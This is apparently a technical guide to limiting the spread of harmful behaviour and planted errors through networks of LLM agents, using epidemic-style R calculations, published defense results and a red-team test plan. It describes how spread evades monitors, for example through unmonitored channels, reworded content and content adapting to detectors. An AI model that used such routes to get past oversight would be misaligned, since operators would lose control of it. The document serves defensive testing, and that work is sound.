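*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) calculates how the risk of harm depends on whether each agent starts more or fewer than one other agent on average. In its model, each agent has a 0.5% chance of causing harm. The chance of at least one harmful act is 1.2% if agents start an average of 0.6 others each, 9.7% if they start one, and 52% if they start 1.4. Making every agent 500 times safer reduces the chance to 0.0025% at an average of 0.6, but only to 51% at 1.4, because about half of the systems with that average never stop growing.

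How much a cut helps therefore depends on where R starts. In the SIR model, a 20% cut from 1.5 to 1.2 lowers the share of agents eventually affected from 58% to 31%. The same percentage cut from 4 to 3.2 lowers that share only from 98% to 95%. If R were 5, the throttle, quarantine and filter together would lower it to 2.1, and 82% of agents would still be affected.

### When the effects don't multiply

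The calculation assumes that the measures are independent, meaning that each removes the same share of the spread whatever the others have removed. This assumption fails if the quarantine and the filter use the same detector. The quarantine holds everything the detector recognizes, so the filter receives only what the detector missed and removes nothing more. R is then 1.05 instead of 0.84, although each measure would look effective if tested alone.

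Measures can also overlap by acting on the same agents. Suppose hubs and ordinary agents each contribute 1.0 to an R of 2.0. Two measures that each halve transmission from the hubs reduce R to 0.25 + 1.0 = 1.25. If one of them halved transmission from the ordinary agents instead, R would fall to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

Some measures do little unless they are combined. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that splits agents' messages into single claims, checks each claim, and blocks or reverses the false ones. With its strictest settings, the guard kept a planted error out of the final output in 94% of runs in the main tests. In a separate test, checking without blocking kept the error out in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defense, and still used almost five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Blocking without checking kept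 it out in only 14.4% of runs. Multiplying the separate effects of checking and blocking would have greatly underestimated their combined effect.

Multiplication better predicts the combined effect of the defenses in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). The amplification score for false claims was 1.34 with no defense, 1.26 with agent isolation alone and 1.18 with outside verification alone. Multiplying those two reductions predicts a score of 1.11 for both defenses together. The measured score for both plus trust weighting was 1.08.

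### Combined measures on Twitter

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known estimate of what a combination of measures can achieve, in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. In the model, each post adds to a topic's visibility in proportion to its author's follower count, and visibility fades over time. They then simulated various measures and counted the posts that remained.

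| Measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts on a false story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts on a false story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce each story's visibility by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompt users so that they share 10% less | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after involvement in three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| More aggressive combination | 63.0% |

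The top three rows assume that the platform catches every false story, which is unrealistic. The modest combination reduced the visibility of only 5% of content after two hours and removed a fifth of that content two hours later. It also included the 10% prompt, kept previously banned accounts off the platform, and applied the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers. The aggressive version doubled several of these settings but gained only ten more percentage points.

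Most of the modest combination's effect must have come from the prompt and the bans, because the other measures affected so little content. The paper reports that keeping 1,504 banned accounts off the platform reduced posts by 30%, but it gives an interval of 10.2% to 22.7% for that figure, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Multiplying the separate effects of the prompt and the bans gives a reduction of 42–55%, depending on which number is right. The combined result of 53.3% falls within that range, so it is not evidence that the measures strengthened one another.

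The model simulated 10.8 million posts in total, close to the 10.4 million observed. That supports its account of how the stories spread without measures, but not its predictions of what the measures would do, which nobody has tested on the platform.

Furutani, Shibahara and Akiyama (2026), in *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread*, point out that Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose the strength of their measures rather than estimating it from experiments, and that they left out the network. Their own simulation used a real network of 14,991 Twitter users and effect sizes from surveys. Prompts reduced people's willingness to share misinformation by 14%, inoculation by 20% and added context by 34%, but inoculation reached only a fifth of users and context arrived only after 80% of the spread had occurred.

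Each measure alone reduced the final spread by about 5–10%, and all three together reduced it by about 18%. Making them somewhat stronger and extending their reach raised the combined reduction to about 30%. The combined figures may be too high, because Furutani and colleagues assumed that the measures' effects were independent, and people who have already become more careful may respond less to another prompt.

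Furutani and colleagues tested only measures that influence users, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tested banning accounts and removing posts. Neither study's percentage carries over to agents, whose filters can be far stronger or weaker than a prompt is for people. Inoculating the users closest to the source barely helped, because each inoculated user was only slightly less likely to share. This finding probably does apply to agents, so a weak filter would do little even at a well-chosen position.

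*The limits of epidemiological models of misinformation* objects more broadly that misinformation differs from disease in ways that make such models much less accurate than their users suggest. One of its arguments is about how researchers measure misinformation. An operator can avoid part of the measurement problem by tracking one planted marker, but still has to check whether the model's predictions are accurate.

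### What a simulation of hateful posts found

Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, compared how much countermeasures limit the spread of hateful and harmless posts. Huang collected three widely shared hateful posts and one harmless one from the social network Bluesky. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each user was to reshare a post, given the user's profile, the post's text and what the accounts that user followed had done.

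| Measure | Reduction in hateful resharing | Reduction in harmless resharing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Delay of 6 hours | 42% | 13% |
| Removing the 10% of users most engaged with toxic content | 10.2% (two of the three posts) | 5.7% |
| Warning label | −19.6% (resharing grew) | 29.7% |
| No resharing beyond the first hop | 11.7% | 74.0% |

Huang considers removing users the best of these trade-offs, although the third hateful post spread further after the removals. Huang attributes the increase to that post's sparse network, but it may also be due to chance, because the study ran each simulation only three times. The warning label's harmful effect came mostly from the same post. In a further test of 15 versions of the label, resharing of that post grew by 45% on average, compared with 2% and 0.2% for the other two posts.

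The figures for delays are probably too favorable. The simulation let each post spread in full and then deleted the reshares from the first few hours. A real delay would postpone many of those reshares rather than prevent them.

The simulation matched real spread only in part. As on Bluesky, hostile users did nearly all the resharing of hateful posts. But the instructions for GPT-4o-mini specified that hostile users reshare inflammatory content at high rates, so this match is weak evidence. Even if every user who saw a post in the simulated network had reshared it, the hateful posts would have reached only 8–24% of their real size, compared with 87% for the harmless one. Huang suspects that the rest of the spread came through Bluesky's recommended feeds.

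Limiting hops failed here because most people reshared the hateful posts directly from the original, while the harmless post traveled in chains of up to 40 hops. But three other hateful posts that Huang collected did travel in long chains, so an operator should check how long the chains are in real outbreaks before choosing a hop limit. Huang tested the measures only one at a time, so the study can't show how well they work together.

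### Counting the costs

A defense can stop harmful behavior from spreading by keeping the agents from doing their work. Xie and colleagues therefore counted how often teams produced an output that was both usable and free of the planted error. The table compares three settings of their guard with three other defenses: agents that review their own messages, a filter for whole messages (AGrail), and a check on which agent may act next (CFG).

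| Defense | Error kept out | Usable and error-free | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guard, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Guard, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Guard, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail produces few usable outputs, so it is less effective and less efficient than it first appears. The token figures cover only successful runs. If failed runs used as many tokens, AGrail would need about 180,000 tokens for each usable output, compared with about 24,000 for the fast guard. The strict guard used nearly three times as many tokens as the fast one to raise the success rate from 88% to 93%. The extra tokens may be worthwhile for payments but not for routine summaries.

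An operator should also count reviewers' hours, delays to urgent messages, and requests that agents wrongly refuse. The number of wrongly refused requests can vary greatly between defenses that protect about equally well, as the comparison of vaccines and written instructions showed.

False alarms add up as measures accumulate. If three independent filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, together they flag about 3%. Using the same detector three times would keep the figure at 1% but add no protection.

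Measures have multiplicative effects on R, so the fair way to compare them is by the useful work lost per unit reduction in ln R. Suppose a throttle cuts contacts by 30% and reduces useful work by 6%, while a filter cuts adoption by 20% and reduces useful work by 5%. The throttle lowers ln R by −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and the filter by −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The throttle therefore loses about 17 percentage points of work per unit and the filter about 22, so the throttle is more efficient. Bringing R from 2.0 down to 1 takes a total reduction of ln 2 = 0.69 units.

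### Enough links for good answers, too few for spread

Throttling has a less visible drawback, because agents that exchange fewer messages have fewer chances to correct one another. Niu and colleagues worked out when a network can have enough links for reliable answers and still keep R below 1.

In their model, each agent forms its own answer, which is correct with probability *p*, and takes a majority vote with its neighbors. The target accuracy sets a minimum number of links per agent, k\*. If *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts an error, and τ is the average number of exposures per link while the sender is affected, then a network in which every agent has *k* links has

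R = qτk

The number of links therefore has to satisfy

k\* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

If k\* is at least 1/(qτ), no arrangement of links meets both requirements. Unequal numbers of links make the requirements harder to meet, because hubs raise R without helping the agent with the fewest neighbors.

Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, and a target of 90%. Each agent then needs at least 16 links. With τ = 0.12, the results depend on how easily agents adopt errors:

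| Adoption chance *q* | R with 16 links | Most links that keep R below 1 | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (every other agent) | 16–31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16–24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | none |

A filter can therefore make a network workable when throttling alone can't. Halving the adoption chance from 2/3 to 1/3 makes 16 to 24 links workable, provided the filter doesn't also block correct answers. More accurate agents help even more. If each were right 80% of the time, four links would be enough for 90% accuracy, and R would be only 0.32 even with the highest adoption chance.

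The boundary is less sharp in a real network of this size. In simulations with q = 1/3, at least seven of the 32 agents became affected in 4.6% of runs with 16 links, even though R was only 0.64, and in 19.6% of runs with 30 links.

The accuracy calculation also assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If all the agents share the same wrong answer on 12% of questions, adding links can't raise accuracy to 90% and only adds risk. The upper limit on links applies only if each new link adds traffic.

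### Testing the combination

The test should run on an isolated copy of the network, with a harmless marker behavior that agents could plausibly pass on, such as adding a code word to every file. The basic sequence is:

1. Run ordinary tasks without defenses or a marker, to measure normal work and traffic.
2. Plant the marker without defenses, to measure how far it spreads.
3. Turn on the defenses and run the same tasks without the marker, to count false alarms and lost work.
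4. Plant the marker with the defenses on.
5. Let testers study the defenses and adapt the marker.

The test can show a benefit only if the marker spreads in step 2. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim without any defense, it rarely reached the final output in most of their tests, so even a useless defense would have looked nearly perfect. When they disguised the same kind of claim as ordinary work, it usually reached the final output in at least 85% of runs on five of the six platforms.

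**Starting points.** Across runs, the marker should start at a hub, an ordinary agent, an agent that connects two teams, and a shared file. Some runs should start with two neighboring agents, in case the behavior needs more than one source to spread. Niu and colleagues' experiment is a good model. They ran each of 36 tasks on all three networks and rotated which agent started the false claim. Because each task served as its own comparison, the result was clear despite the small sample. Going from two links to five increased the number of directly affected agents in 24 tasks and reduced it in none.

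**Whole networks.** Operators should test defenses by assigning them at random to whole networks, or to separate runs of the same network. Within one network, filtered agents also protect their unfiltered neighbors. If a filter given to a random half of the agents stops the outbreak, both halves stay healthy and the filter appears to do nothing. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) likewise warn in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* that experiments on individual users often miss collective effects.

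The number of runs then matters more than the number of agents. If agents' outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.5, 20 runs with 50 agents each provide about as much information as 39 independent agents (1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39). An operator needs roughly 20 runs with the defense and 20 without to detect a fall in the chance of an outbreak from 50% to 10%.

Three measures, each on or off, give eight combinations. If the operator runs each combination 20 times, they can compare 80 runs with any given measure to 80 without it, and also check whether the measures' effects are independent. Suppose R is 2.0 with no measures, 1.5 with the quarantine alone and 1.6 with the filter alone. If the effects were independent, using both would give 1.2. If the measured value is 1.5, the filter adds nothing to the quarantine, and the two probably miss the same harmful content.

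**Size and duration.** A test on a small network can understate the risk. In *WolfSociety* (2026), a simulation of financial markets, larger populations collapsed at a smaller fraction of harmful agents. Nearly all of those agents followed fixed rules, so the result is a reason to test at several sizes but doesn't support a stronger conclusion. The test also needs to run for several rounds of transmission. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the median time from one agent becoming affected to the next agent catching the content from it was ten time steps, so a 20-step test would cover only about two rounds.

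Full runs are expensive, so testing single agents first can help narrow down the options. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to predict a network's behavior from one agent's responses to different numbers of neighbors. The method is less accurate in networks with tight clusters, and its evidence comes from one model, one prompt and four posts. It can rule out weak defenses, but the remaining ones still need a full run.

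**Adaptive attempts.** Testers should see why each attempt failed and get a fixed number of further attempts. The operator should report results before and after adaptation separately. A skill scanner described earlier blocked every original attack but none of the adapted ones, and averaging the two results would have hidden that failure.

The operator should set a pass mark for each outcome before the test begins:

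| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Final reach | Share of agents affected at the end, on average and in the worst run |
| Speed | Time until 10% of agents are affected |
| Useful work | Correct tasks completed, with tokens and time for failed runs included |
| False alarms | Harmless items held, healthy agents cut off and hours of review |

### Signs of failure

Some warning signs can appear while the main figures still look good, so the operator should watch for them during the test and afterwards.

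| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shows the marker without any logged contact that carried it | Spread has moved to an unmonitored channel | Search caches, shared accounts and outside pages that the agent could reach |
| Messages fall but new cases don't | Agents are leaving the content in files, or putting more in each message | Count readers of each text across all channels |
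| Exact copies disappear but the behavior continues | Agents are rewording the content | Compare meanings and track where files came from |
| Cases arrive later but reach the same total | The defense only delays the spread | Use the extra time to clean agents, or cut R further |
| Cases return after a cleanup | A carrier or an affected memory remains | Trace the first new case back to what it read |
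| The quarantine and the filter miss the same items | They share a detector or a model | Replace one of them with a different kind of check |
| Alarms drop suddenly while traffic stays normal | The detector has broken, or the content has adapted to it | Send known test items through the detector |
| Spread falls and completed work falls with it | The defense is blocking the team | Compare usable outputs with the run without defenses |

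The operator should repeat the test after changing the model, adding a channel or giving agents new tools. Any of these can make agents more likely to adopt harmful behavior or give it a new route to spread, even if the defenses stay the same.
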